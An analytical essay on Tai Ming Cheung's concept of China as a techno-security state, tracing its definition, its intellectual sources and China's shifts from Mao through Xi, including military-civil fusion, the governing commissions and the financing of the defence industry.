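# Tai Ming Cheung's Concept of the Techno-Security State

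## What Cheung means by a techno-security state

A techno-security state is a country that puts national security first and pursues it through new technology, organising research and much of its industry for that purpose. The political scientist Tai Ming Cheung developed the concept to explain China under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader since 2012. For about three decades before Xi, China's leaders put economic growth ahead of security. Cheung argues that Xi has made security at least as high a priority as growth, and that Chinese policies on science, industry and the armed forces are now parts of a single project.

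Cheung directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation and teaches in San Diego. He worked as a journalist in Asia before earning a doctorate in war studies. His earlier book, *Fortifying China* (2009), dealt mainly with the defence industry, and *Innovate to Dominate* (Cornell University Press, 2022) is much broader. The US Department of Defense funded the research, which took a decade according to Bitzinger (2023), whose review is also titled *Innovate to Dominate*. In a UC San Diego interview, again titled *Innovate to Dominate*, Cheung recalled that the United States still saw China as a partner when he started, but saw it as a competitor and even a threat by the time he finished. Despite its Pentagon funding, the book is less alarmist than its title. According to The China Project's review, *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, Cheung thinks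 Washington has exaggerated how far China has merged its civilian and military economies, and he compares the American response to taking a sledgehammer to a nail.

### The definition

Cheung gave an early, simpler definition in a Paris lecture, *China's Rise as a Global Military Technological Power* (2018). He described a state that directs its development efforts toward "expansive national security requirements", above all by cultivating strategic technologies and industries. He identified such a state's priority but did not explain the reason for it. He repeats his later, fuller definition almost word for word in the papers he drew from the book, such as the policy brief *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance* (2022).

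In the later definition, a techno-security state is "innovation-centered", meaning that it looks to new technology for its power, and "security-maximizing". It gives priority to building technological, defence and national security capabilities. The definition also includes two causes: the leadership perceives heightened threats, and domestic coalitions that favour security have a powerful influence on policy.

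In a short chapter, *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, Cheung says that "national security" covers intelligence, internal security, cyber and surveillance, so the term includes systems for watching the country's own citizens as well as missiles. "Maximizing" is too strong if taken literally, and makes better sense as "giving security unusually heavy weight". Cheung told the Paris audience that economic development remains important to Xi, partly because Chinese leaders learned from the Soviet collapse that a regime can ruin itself by neglecting the economy for the sake of security. A leader who has learned that lesson will sometimes give up a little security for growth.

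Of the two causes, perceived threat explains more. Cheung says in *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, a paper for a Japanese defence symposium, that no single shock set off Xi's turn to security. China's position had not become radically worse in the early 2010s, but its new leaders saw it differently, and they most feared political trouble at home. So anyone applying the concept has to study what leaders believe, not just their neighbours' military strength. This makes the concept harder to test, because a researcher who infers fear from a military build-up can't then use that fear to explain the build-up. Cheung mostly avoids this circular reasoning by working from speeches and strategy documents, though leaders also have reasons to exaggerate danger in speeches.

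Cheung pays much less attention to domestic coalitions. The symposium paper leaves them out of its main drivers of the Chinese case, which are threat perception, central coordination from the top and dependence on foreign technology. They are also missing from the five factors that Cheung uses in the policy brief to explain how techno-security states are made up and how they perform. The reason may be that Xi holds so much power that it is hard to tell whether a coalition is pushing him or he is assembling one. A detail in Cheung's later report, *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025), suggests that Xi is doing some assembling, as a sizable group of officials with techno-security ties now sits in the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and in key state agencies.

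### How security, innovation and growth are meant to work together

Cheung quotes Xi's description of security and development as "two wheels in the same driving mechanism" to show how the leadership thinks. The reasoning is roughly that a growing economy pays for laboratories and weapons, and the laboratories produce better weapons as well as better products, which keep the economy growing. A strong security apparatus then protects this arrangement from foreign pressure and unrest.

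The arrangement depends on technology moving between the military and civilian sides. Cheung includes "spin-off", in which civilian firms take up military technology, and "spin-on", in which the armed forces take up civilian technology, among the principles behind Xi's approach. If neither happens, military research is only a cost to the rest of the economy, which was broadly the Soviet Union's problem. This is why Cheung writes so much about military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its separate civilian and defence economies.

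The same links can also do harm. In a podcast interview, *Book Talk* (2022), Cheung said that China's way of developing technology does badly when the economy is weak or money runs short. Political control can also hurt innovation. Cheung warned that the abrupt crackdowns on big technology companies and the private sector threatened to disrupt China's move to self-reliance. A techno-security state therefore hopes to achieve mutual reinforcement, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

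### Where the idea comes from

Cheung builds on four older ideas about the state. The developmental state, a term first applied to postwar Japan, puts economic growth first and steers industry towards it with subsidies, protection and favoured firms. The national security state keeps a permanent apparatus of soldiers, spies and planners ready for danger. The defence industrial state maintains a large arms industry and shapes policy around that industry's needs. The entrepreneurial state, an idea popularised by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, invests in risky technology before private investors will.

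The closest comparison to the techno-security state is the developmental state, which can use nearly identical methods for a different purpose. According to the summary of a talk by Cheung at Yale-NUS College, Asia's postwar success owed much to putting growth ahead of national security, and China eagerly adopted that approach from the 1980s. A techno-security state, roughly as Cheung means it, keeps the planners and subsidies but makes security its top aim.

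The entrepreneurial state contributes a reason for public spending. One of the principles Cheung gave in Paris is that the state must invest in critical technologies because the risks are high and the research is long and costly. Mazzucato's admirers would say the same about clean energy. Cheang warns in *Why mission-directed governance risks authoritarianism* that a government which consistently mobilises society around missions tends to end up with one overriding mission, and uses East Asia's developmental states to support the argument. Cheang is criticising the entrepreneurial state, but the argument also applies well to the techno-security state, because national security is an obvious candidate for the overriding mission.

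The policy brief also names four earlier studies of how technology and security shape the state. Two of them, by Aaron Friedberg and Linda Weiss, are about the United States, which helps explain why the concept Cheung built for China can also apply there. A third, Richard Samuels's account of Japan in *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), most closely resembles Cheung's concept.

Samuels called Japan's approach techno-nationalism, the belief that a nation's technology is a matter of its security, whoever makes it. In Bitzinger's summary, Japan acquired technology, often from abroad, spread it through the national economy and then nurtured its own research on that base. Samuels calls these steps indigenisation, diffusion and nurturing. Bitzinger regards China's method of mastering and improving on foreign technology as just another example of this approach, and points out that South Korea did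 much the same with cars and ships, and Brazil with aircraft. Cheung's Paris principles partly support his view, since they include nurturing home-grown capacity, absorbing foreign technology to catch up, and diffusion as a long-term goal.

But two items on the same list fit postwar Japan badly: that military considerations should be paramount and that the state should concentrate on "big science" mega-projects. Japan lived under American protection, kept its armed forces small, and valued defence work largely for what it could teach civilian industry. Japan was thus techno-nationalist but not a techno-security state, because the two differ in what the technology is for. The phrase "rich nation, strong army" is much older than either case, and Cheung traces the underlying idea of national strengthening to imperial China.

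### How techno-security states differ

In the book Cheung compares such states on five considerations. The most important is whether a state is statist, directing technology from the top, or anti-statist, letting markets and private firms lead. Cheung puts China firmly at the statist end because the party-state dominates ownership, control and management. He puts the United States at the other end because of its belief in limited government and a leading role for private business. To secure cooperation, Chinese authorities have relied on administrative orders and penalties, which Cheung calls "controlled interdependence". Washington shares costs and offers rewards so that a firm can make a profit while meeting a military need, which he calls "governed interdependence". Cheung saw signs in the late 2010s that Beijing was moving towards a looser system in which the state sets broad directions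 and draws on financial markets, but the 2021 crackdown on companies such as Alibaba and Tencent made him doubt that shift.

A techno-security state's posture can also be offensive or defensive. A defensive state builds up its own resources and wants to keep things as they are, whereas an offensive one looks abroad for allies and treats security as zero-sum. The China Project's review reports that Cheung sees China moving to an offensive posture in the Asia-Pacific while remaining defensive in the wider world. The same review describes the United States as trying to preserve its dominance. That aim sounds defensive, but Washington has pursued it with offensive measures such as export controls, so aims and methods may need separate labels.

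Cheung also considers how far a country has integrated its security, innovation and economic systems. China scores lower than its centralised politics might suggest. Chinese professionals typically spend their whole careers inside one bureaucratic system, and Cheung warns that a fragmented techno-security state will be "severely handicapped" against its rivals. He says that several American agencies with separate missions coordinate closely, but that the American defence establishment has cut itself off from much of the most innovative commercial business.

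Cheung places China below the United States on self-sufficiency, even though China is the more statist of the two. China badly wants self-reliance but still depends heavily on foreign technology and know-how, a condition that Cheung calls "techno-nationalist dependence". The United States, with its open markets, can meet its own security needs and also sell to others ("techno-nationalist primacy"). Cheung adds that American primacy has become a handicap in one respect. As the American share of the world's research spending shrinks, the country needs foreign partners more, but old habits hinder cooperation. Even technology-sharing with Canada, Britain and Australia has met political and bureaucratic hurdles.

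The last consideration is the blurring of military and civilian technology. The United States is well ahead of China, which Cheung judges to be at an early stage. American examples include federally funded research centres, consortia of companies and universities, and other bodies that are neither wholly public nor wholly private. Blurring also has a disadvantage for the American government, because much of the technology that the Defense Department wants now begins in civilian companies, and the department often adopts it late. In *The Grand Race for Techno-Security Leadership*, Cheung and Mahnken (2022) put the department's share of global research and development spending at 3.6 percent at the start of the 2020s, down from 36 percent in 1960.

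This consideration is hard to separate from integration. In principle, integration concerns institutions, while this consideration concerns the technology itself, since a chip can be used in both a phone and a missile even in a country whose ministries never communicate. Cheung's term "hybridization" spans both, covering mergers between public and private bodies and between civilian and defence sectors.

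### Which states qualify

Cheung's list of techno-security states includes imperial Britain, Nazi Germany, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States and China. It is a strange group, and applying his definition to it shows which parts of the definition are strict and which are loose.

Israel easily fits the definition of a techno-security state. It has had hostile neighbours since its founding, treats a technical edge as necessary for survival, and has a civilian technology sector with many people who trained in the armed forces. Russia fits fairly easily too. Cheung said in the podcast that Russia's military-industrial complex had become even more important with the war in Ukraine.

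North Korea fits the definition less easily. Its rulers feel threatened and put weapons first, but innovation there is limited to a handful of weapons programmes, and there is very little economic growth for security to reinforce. If it counts as a techno-security state, the definition can't require a thriving economy. Nazi Germany is similarly hard to call "innovation-centered", because the regime drove many of its best scientists out of the country before pouring money into rockets and jet aircraft. The term therefore has to describe a government's aims, however badly it pursues them. Including imperial Britain broadens the category in another way, since it was a free-trading power that bought many of its warships from private yards.

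The definition excludes rich, inventive countries that don't put security first, such as postwar Japan. It also excludes states that feel threatened but buy their weapons abroad, as the Gulf monarchies largely have. The most revealing exclusion is China from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao, which Cheung classes as a developmental state even though it was building missiles and stealth aircraft by the end of that period. The distinction therefore depends on a government's priorities, which are a matter of degree, and the definition sets no threshold for "heightened" threat or "expansive" requirements.

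The China Project gives the book's figures as about 6 percent of GDP for the American techno-security state and 3.5 percent for the Chinese one, so on spending alone, America would be the clearer example. The category is so broad that knowing a country belongs to it predicts rather little, and most of the useful information is in the five considerations.

### The anti-statist member

The United States is also an awkward case because it has an ideology of limited government, while Cheung calls the state's pivotal role in developing technology a "core premise" of the concept.

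Cheung writes that American anti-statism has always coexisted with strong forces in favour of state action, which have let the government exert a powerful influence on the system, just as market forces have gained some ground in China. In defence, he said in the podcast, the government supplies much of the funding and says what the military wants, then leaves private companies to work out how to deliver it. On this reading, a state can be pivotal as a customer and funder without owning the factories.

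The answer is reasonable and fits the Cold War well. But it weakens the premise, because "pivotal" then covers both a party that runs the laboratories and a ministry that places orders with them. It also makes whether the United States counts as a techno-security state depend on the government's importance as a customer, which is shrinking according to Cheung's own figures. He and Mahnken warn that the American system risks becoming a follower of commercial technology.

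Cheung uses the term in two senses. His definition describes a whole state with a certain set of priorities, but elsewhere he uses the term for one sector within a country. He estimates China's techno-security state at less than 10 percent of GDP, counting state funding, financial investment, the defence industry and dual-use sectors such as shipbuilding, and he says the rest of the economy poses no threat to anyone. Cheung and Mahnken write of a techno-security "system" where Cheung alone writes "state", and "system" suits the American case better. The United States plainly has a large techno-security sector in which the government matters a great deal, but it is much more doubtful that the country as a whole puts security first, and for most of the past thirty years it probably did not.

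Cheung's advice to Washington has shifted slightly towards the statist end of his scale. In 2022 he and Mahnken wanted the United States to revive its partnerships with business and its work with allies. By 2025 Cheung still thought the bottom-up, market-led approach had been very successful, but he found the leadership of American science policy fragmented and too junior, and he recommended putting a cabinet-level department in charge of it.

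## How Cheung divides China's history from Mao to Xi

In Cheung's account, China has been a techno-security state twice. Version 1.0 grew up under Mao Zedong from the 1950s. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao died in 1976, turned it into a developmental state, and China stayed one under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. Xi has been building version 2.0 since 2012. (Cheung also numbers the versions of his model of how China develops technology, but there version 1.0 runs from the 1950s right up to Xi.)

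### Mao and the bomb

Version 1.0 had five features. China faced acute threats from abroad, and its leaders wanted to be self-sufficient in strategic weapons, mainly nuclear arms and the missiles to carry them. The defence industry dominated the economy. Central planners decided where money and people went, and soldiers and weapons scientists were close to the top leaders.

In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (2023), Cheung said that China's main enemy was the United States until the early 1960s and the Soviet Union from the mid-to-late 1960s to the end of the 1970s. China was very poor, so its leaders could properly fund only a few military projects. Most of the money went to Two Bombs, One Satellite. Cheung uses that name for nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites, while Leveringhaus (2022), in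 *How China learned to love the bomb*, uses it for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the first satellite.

Mao authorised the development of an atomic bomb in January 1955, largely in response to American nuclear threats, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). The Soviet Union helped a great deal at first. Its engineers worked on a weapons research base, a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, a plutonium reactor and the Lop Nur test site, and in 1957 the Soviet government promised China a prototype bomb.

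Moscow went back on that promise in June 1959. Soviet leaders explained in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) that handing over a sample bomb and design data could wreck the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, and that China would need at least two more years to produce bomb material anyway. Shen and Xia, who draw on Chinese and Russian archives in *Between aid and restriction*, say Moscow backed out because China's confrontation with the United States over the Taiwan Strait in 1958 had unnerved the Russians. By August 1960 Moscow had recalled all its specialists from the weapons programme.

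The Chinese renamed the project 596, after June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal. Mao's Great Leap Forward had caused a famine that killed tens of millions, and in 1961 officials argued over whether to go on with the bomb, but Mao insisted on it. The next year the party set up a Central Special Commission to run every project in the programme from the top. The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, and China exploded a 22-kiloton device that October. It tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in October 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after the first explosion. It launched the satellite in April 1970.

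Cheung says the strategic weapons sector mostly did original work because it couldn't get foreign technology. That is fair for the years after 1960 but overstates the originality of the programme as a whole. Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet aid laid the programme's foundation, and several leading scientists had trained in the West. One of them, Qian Sanqiang, spent part of the summer of 1959 in East Germany going over the design of the American plutonium bomb with Klaus Fuchs, the former Soviet spy. Originality was also rare outside this sector. Most Chinese science was imitative, and conventional arms depended on Soviet designs. Even the strategic weapons were produced only in small numbers.

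The party has preferred a simpler story of the programme. Leveringhaus points out that official commemoration leaves out the Soviet help and took off only after 1999, when the leadership created a medal for the programme. In 2018 Xi used the programme to argue that China must again "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves". Historians at the Chinese Academy of Sciences still draw policy lessons from it. Jiao and Sun (2025), in *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, treat it as a precedent for technological self-reliance today.

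### Deng's developmental state

Deng put economic growth first from the end of the 1970s. In 1984 the leadership concluded that a major war was no longer a danger, and the following year it announced a cut of a million troops. Weapons orders fell sharply, and defence factories switched to making civilian goods such as motorcycles and refrigerators.

The order of events fits poorly with a theory in which perceived threat is the main driver. Deng had chosen growth several years before the 1984 finding, while China's war planners were still focused on the Soviet Union. The finding made deeper military cuts possible, but it probably confirmed a choice he had already made for economic and political reasons.

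In *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (2018), Cheung writes that the defence industry lost experienced workers and much of its ability to manufacture because of the cuts, and was still trying to recover decades later. The big state arms makers survived, but they obstructed innovation to protect their own interests until the end of the 1990s.

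Weapons scientists kept some access to senior leaders even though they lost most of their funding. Zhu Guangya, a leader of the nuclear weapons effort, met Deng and other senior figures in 1978 and 1979 to discuss priorities, according to a history of China's neutron bomb from NDU Press (2015). In March 1986, four veteran scientists wrote to Deng to warn that China would fall behind as the United States and Europe spent heavily on advanced technology. Deng approved their proposal within days, and the resulting 863 programme was named after the year and month of the letter. It funded research in fields such as space, lasers, computing and biotechnology. Cheung sees it as a rescue of strategic research on a "shoestring" budget. The programme kept laboratories and teams going while the armed forces were buying little.

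### The revival under Jiang and Hu

Three events brought military technology back into favour. The American-led victory over Iraq in 1991 alarmed Chinese commanders because it showed how badly their forces would do against precision weapons. In 1993 Jiang told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. In 1995 and 1996 China tried to intimidate Taiwan, and the United States sent aircraft carriers in response.

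The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had the greatest effect. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia, an American B-2 hit the building with five guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people, according to War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade*. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a review of a book by the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, Beijing believed it was deliberate.

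China responded with the 995 programme, again named after the date. Top leaders directly oversaw the programme, which was meant to keep American forces at a distance in a war near China. It started work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. The programme long outlived the crisis, and in 2023 Cheung put the small group of leaders in charge of it first on his list of bodies that decide on China's future weapons.

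In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham describes how the decision came about. Jiang had no strong views on which weapons to buy. He told the PLA to look urgently for more leverage over the United States, and its chief of staff warned that it had to learn to "win from a position of inferiority". Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and recommended weapons that could frighten a stronger enemy without China threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Zhu Guangya, who was still advising on armaments in the 1990s, doubted that threatening first use would work against another nuclear power. So weapons scientists from Mao's era still had influence, though Jiang made them compete with a growing civilian economy for money.

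Under Hu, growth and security became more evenly balanced. PLA writings from the 2000s suggest that the United States had become China's main "strategic opponent", a milder term than enemy. In 2006 Hu's government began a fifteen-year science plan with sixteen very large projects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *A Global Contest for Power and Influence* (2020) dates the start of China's successive waves of industrial policy to the same year. Cheung still places Hu in the developmental period because growth remained by far the most important national goal.

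### Why Xi turned to security

Hu told the party congress of November 2012 that the global balance of forces was moving in favour of peace. Xi, who took over at that congress, had a much darker view. Cheung traces this view to the fall of the Soviet Union and to Xi's long career as a provincial official, which had taught him to worry about the party and conditions at home. In a speech soon after taking power, Xi discussed why the Soviet party had collapsed and attacked the dismissal of Lenin, Stalin and Soviet history as "historic nihilism". In Cheung's account, Xi responded by purifying the party's ideology and building up a repressive security state, even though China in the 2010s looked little like the Soviet Union in its last years.

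By 2014 the official view was that China faced the most complicated internal and external conditions in its history. Cheung argues that Xi was referring to the complexity of the dangers, not their gravity. The claim would otherwise sound absurd, because China had lived through American nuclear threats and border fighting with the Soviet Union. Xi thought the worst dangers were political and internal and that many had yet to appear, so he could find good reasons for a strong security state even in a quiet year.

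This explanation depends heavily on Xi himself. Under Jiang, specific events came before specific weapons, so a historian can check the link, but there is no such event for Xi. Cheung's 2018 brief partly fills this gap by ranking sustained support from top leaders above outside threats as a driver of defence innovation. But if Xi was himself the catalyst, another leader facing the same conditions in 2012 might well have kept Hu's priorities.

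### Scoring the periods

The table applies the five elements of Cheung's definition to each period. The scores are an interpretation of his account and not his own.

| Element | Mao | Deng | Jiang and Hu | Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on innovation | Partly: strategic weapons only | Partly: mostly imported technology | Partly, and rising | Yes |
| Gives security unusually heavy weight | Yes | No | No: growth still first | Yes, alongside growth |
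| Puts building technological, defence and security capabilities first | Yes, within narrow limits | No | Partly: the 995 programme | Yes |
| Perceives heightened threats | Yes | No, from 1984 | Partly, especially from 1999 | Yes |
| Strong domestic coalitions for security | Yes | Weak, with some access | Partly | Yes, though Xi may be assembling them |

Mao's China scores well on everything except innovation, where its achievements were brilliant but few. The column for Jiang and Hu is the hardest to fill in because four of its five scores are "partly". Someone who cared most about weapons could reasonably start version 2.0 in 1999. Cheung's later date depends on the second row, which shows how the state ranked security against growth.

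### Fravel's objection

Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, sees much less of a break. Early in Xi's rule, he and Dennis Blasko argued in The Diplomat that Xi's military policies showed "far more continuity" with the past than most people thought. Fravel's best evidence comes from the military strategic guidelines, the classified instructions that tell the PLA what kind of war to prepare for. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (2018), he counts nine sets of guidelines since 1949 and regards only those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes.

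Xi first revised the military strategic guideline in 2014, replacing "winning local wars under the conditions of informationization" with "winning informationized local wars", which removed four characters from the Chinese. In China Brief's *China's New Military Strategy*, Fravel called this an evolution, though he noted a new emphasis on fighting at sea. The 2019 revision was even smaller. In *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, Wuthnow and Fravel (2022) searched PLA and party sources for new wording in any of a guideline's six components and found little besides a new name.

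Cheung replies that Xi remade old policies and added new ones. For example, military-civil fusion was a middling priority until Xi raised it to the national level in 2015, and China had no national security strategy until that year. Cheung also considers the 2014 guidelines a bigger change than Fravel does. He cites a PLA officer, Luo Derong, who wrote that China should combine military struggle with political and diplomatic struggle.

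Fravel has the better case on the guidelines themselves. Luo's article appeared in 2017, after relations with Washington had worsened, and Cheung concedes that military rivalry with the United States was "still in its infancy" when officials drafted the 2014 text. But the guidelines are a poor measure of what kind of state China is, because a government can spend far more on security and watch its citizens far more closely without changing how its army plans to fight. The major change of 1993 came in the middle of the developmental period and did not mean that Jiang had stopped putting growth first.

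The continuity extends beyond the armed forces, and some of the evidence comes from Cheung's own work. Cheung, Naughton and Hagt (2022) found "extensive continuity" between earlier five-year plans and the first one Xi's administration drew up, for 2016 to 2020. The first stage of Xi's innovation strategy largely sped up projects from Hu's 2006 plan. In his Paris lecture, Cheung said that Xi's principles came from the Maoist era through Jiang and Hu.

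The clearest changes came after 2012. Cheung wrote in 2021 that Xi's innovation strategy assumed a life-or-death struggle between nations well before relations with Washington deteriorated. But his 2025 report says that planners in Xi's first term still expected a peaceful, globalised world and continued access to foreign technology. Cheung now says those expectations began to break down in the second half of the 2010s. In 2017 the first Trump administration declared a great-power competition with China, and Chinese leaders decided that they faced "great changes unseen in a century". By 2023 Xi was telling security officials to adopt "extreme thinking", a phrase he did not explain and soon dropped. This later account gives outside events a larger role than the explanation centred on Xi's preoccupation with the Soviet collapse.

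The evidence on nuclear weapons partly supports both men. Cunningham finds that China has built up its arsenal much faster since 2019 but sees little sign that it has embraced first use, so the forces have changed more than the doctrine. She attributes the build-up mainly to changes in who influences nuclear strategy inside China, a kind of domestic cause that Cheung includes in his definition.

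## The strategies, governing bodies and money of Xi's system

Xi has built his version of the techno-security state around four national strategies, which his officials drew up between 2012 and 2018. They cover security, innovation, the armed forces, and military-civil fusion, which joins the civilian and defence economies. The innovation and military plans have targets that run to mid-century. Cheung gives no such dates for the security doctrine or military-civil fusion, so their progress is harder to judge.

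### The four strategies

Holistic national security is the broadest of Xi's strategies. Under this doctrine, which Xi unveiled in April 2014, officials treat political, economic, technological and social dangers, as well as military ones, as matters of national security. The aim is to protect party rule by catching trouble early. Cheung writes that in practice this has meant building up internal security and the control of information. The doctrine has no obvious end point because it also covers dangers that have yet to appear.

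Xi wants the innovation-driven development strategy (IDDS), which dates from 2016, to turn China from a country that catches up by copying into one that invents. Its first stage ran to 2020 and pushed ahead with large projects from Hu's time, including the C919 airliner, new nuclear reactors and 5G networks. The second stage was originally due to end in 2030, but planners have extended it to 2035. The goal is for China to be a leading innovator by then and a contender for first place in the world by 2050. The strategy's outline mentions military matters briefly but throughout, which suggests to Cheung that they are important and that the drafters didn't want to draw attention to them.

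In a 2024 speech Xi listed five marks of a strong scientific country, including original and disruptive discoveries, a deep pool of talent and influence over science worldwide. As Cheung reports them, none of the five includes a number, so it isn't obvious how anyone will tell in 2035 whether China has become one.

Xi began strengthening the military as soon as he took over in November 2012. The plan has three steps. The PLA had to finish mechanising by 2020, which Cheung thinks it largely did. It must "basically" complete its modernisation by 2035 and become a world-leading force by mid-century. In Cheung's short chapter, the last step brings China level with the United States, while in his symposium paper China overtakes it. The official phrase, "world-class", could mean either. The authorities also set a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, but have never clearly said what it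 is.

Military-civil fusion was the last of the four to take shape. Xi made it a national strategy in March 2015, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019). The leadership approved an outline in March 2018 but did not publish it. The strategy's aim is an economy in which the same laboratories, factories and suppliers can serve both civilian customers and the armed forces.

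In *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, Cheung (2022) added a fifth strategy, economic securitisation, which means protecting the economy from foreign sanctions and broken supply chains. He dates it to the late 2010s and describes the 2018 American sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, as a major wake-up call. In 2020 Xi responded with "dual circulation", a policy of relying more on domestic customers and suppliers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Chinese analysts studied the freezing of Russian assets as something China might face. The fifth strategy fits the concept well, but it suggests that Xi has built parts of the system in reaction to events.

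### Fusion as the link between them

Much of the technology that the PLA and the security services want now comes from civilian laboratories and companies. The innovation strategy can fund that work, but it can't by itself get the results into weapons, because China's defence industry developed in secrecy, with its own suppliers and technical standards. Military-civil fusion is meant to let technology move in both directions between the civilian and defence sectors. Cheung says that as Xi dealt with military modernisation, national security and innovation in his first years, he gradually came to see fusion as a way to connect them.

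Fusion was linked to the IDDS late. Early drafts of the strategy, from 2013 to the start of 2015, left fusion out, according to Cheung and Hagt (2020), in *China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration*. By 2017 the science ministry and the PLA's science commission had a joint plan for research in fields such as artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum technology and new materials.

Cheung and Hagt also rank the ways the defence and civilian economies can mix. The lowest level is complete separation, roughly China's condition in the 1960s and 1970s. The next is conversion, in which arms factories make consumer goods, as they did under Deng. The levels above that are the transfer of finished technologies from one side to the other, research programmes that serve both sides from the start, and civilian companies working on defence projects. The highest level is a single industrial base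 that can produce for either customer. In 2020 China was still well short of that level. Private firms could get defence work, but mostly as third- or fourth-tier component suppliers, and they very rarely dealt directly with the main contractor.

When Xi announced the new strategy to military delegates in March 2015, he said that fusion was still at a preliminary phase and blamed a lack of coordination at the top and lax implementation, Beijing Review (2015) reported. In Cheung and Hagt's account, Hu's efforts had also stalled because of weak patent protection, thin rules on transferring technology, and incompatible standards. Xi created a powerful committee, which can fix poor coordination, but problems with patents and standards take longer to solve. However senior the committee is, a company that fears losing its intellectual property has reason to stay away from defence work.

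Ten years later, in March 2025, Xi was still pressing military delegates on the same subject. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions*, his speech resembled one he gave in 2019, and corruption in the PLA had held back coordination with the arms industry. The foundation took the speech's unusual urgency as a sign that he had not solved the problem.

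### Who governs

The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the civilian economy, and the Central Military Commission runs the armed forces. Coordination between them is difficult because they have equal rank, so neither can give the other orders. Xi has dealt with this by placing party commissions over both.

Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, which first met in April 2014 and oversees security policy at home and abroad. Outsiders learn about the commission mostly from his speeches there, such as one in May 2023 in which he called for "extreme thinking".

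Xi also heads the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, which the party created in January 2017 and which decides national fusion policy. In its first three years it met four times and issued more than a dozen plans, rules and opinions. One concerned turning the secretive defence research institutes into enterprises, and another called on local governments to set up their own fusion groups. The commission has around two dozen senior members from the party, the state and the armed forces. Five came from the Central Military Commission. An official at China's planning agency told Cheung and Hagt that this gave the armed forces a say in running the national economy, which had traditionally been off limits to them.

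The commission's rank is useful because the ordinary regulators are weak. The agency that oversees the arms makers, for instance, has lower political status than the companies.

The Central Science and Technology Commission dates from March 2023 and deals mainly with civilian science of strategic importance. It reviews national science strategies, chooses major research projects, and directs the national laboratories and other elite research bodies. It replaced four older groups, and the science ministry serves as its permanent staff. By mid-2024 more than ten provinces had set up similar commissions, many led jointly by the party secretary and the governor. A third body, the 995 Group under the Central Military Commission, handles defence technology.

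Ding Xuexiang directs the science commission. He trained as a materials scientist, served as Xi's chief of staff and now sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. The authorities revealed his role only in June 2024, more than a year after the commission began, and have not named the other members. Cheung expects Xi to keep the final say, because the commission reports to him either directly or through bodies that he leads.

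This arrangement is in tension with Xi's own innovation strategy, the IDDS, whose outline called for replacing rigid, top-down management with a more decentralised system that drew on expert advice and left more to companies. Cheung now writes that the science commission has brought China almost back to the party-led apparatus of the Cold War. Party leadership and decentralisation could coexist if the commission picked the goals and left the methods to others, but a ministry that has to please both Ding and Xi has little reason to give up control.

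The system also depends on Xi's personal attention. In his 2022 podcast interview, Cheung described Xi as overextended and said that such a powerful leader risks living in an echo chamber. Military-civil fusion was a middling priority for years before Xi took it up, and it could become one again if he lost interest.

### Defence-industry officials in the Politburo

Cheung's definition requires strong domestic coalitions for security, and his best evidence of such a coalition is the Politburo that the party chose in October 2022. Four of its 24 members had made careers in weapons, space or military procurement. Cheung says this share is the highest ever and puts it at nearly 20 percent, though it is about 17 percent.

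Ma Xingrui, then party secretary of Xinjiang, had spent much of his career in the space industry and running the state's defence industry. Yuan Jiajun, another space-industry veteran, became party secretary of Chongqing. Zhang Guoqing managed Norinco, one of China's two main makers of army weapons, from 2008 to 2013. Cheung lists him as party secretary of Guangdong, probably a mistake for Liaoning, which he led until November 2022. He became a vice-premier in March 2023. General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, was in charge of the PLA's armaments from 2012 to 2017.

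The group has partly broken up. Ma left the Xinjiang post in July 2025, and the defence ministry announced in January 2026 that Zhang Youxia was under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law. Outside the Politburo, Jin Zhuanglong, a long-serving defence-industry official, became minister of industry in 2022 and lost the job at the end of 2024, reportedly on suspicion of corruption.

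Cheung calls these men a faction, but he documents only their careers. A shared background in rockets or artillery doesn't show that they pressed for the same policies, and Xi had good reasons to promote them anyway if he wanted people who could run large engineering projects. The later removals also suggest that their power depended on him. The appointments are therefore good evidence that Xi valued defence expertise, but weaker evidence that a security lobby influenced him.

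### Where the money comes from

China's arms makers needed outside money because they earned so little. According to Cheung and Hagt, eleven state-owned groups employed over 1.85 million people and held about $640 billion in assets, which returned only 1.7 percent. Military orders, subsidies and cheap loans were large, but they could not explain how the industry had doubled in size in a decade. The leadership turned to financial markets for funding, hoping investors would also make the companies more efficient.

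One way for an arms group to raise money is to put some of its businesses into a company listed on the stock exchange and sell part of that company to investors, usually keeping a majority. Over a hundred such companies had listed by the time Cheung and Hagt wrote. They raised an estimated $63 billion between 2010 and 2016 through share sales, bond sales and mergers. On average, the groups had turned 33 percent of their assets into securities, so they still had many assets left to sell.

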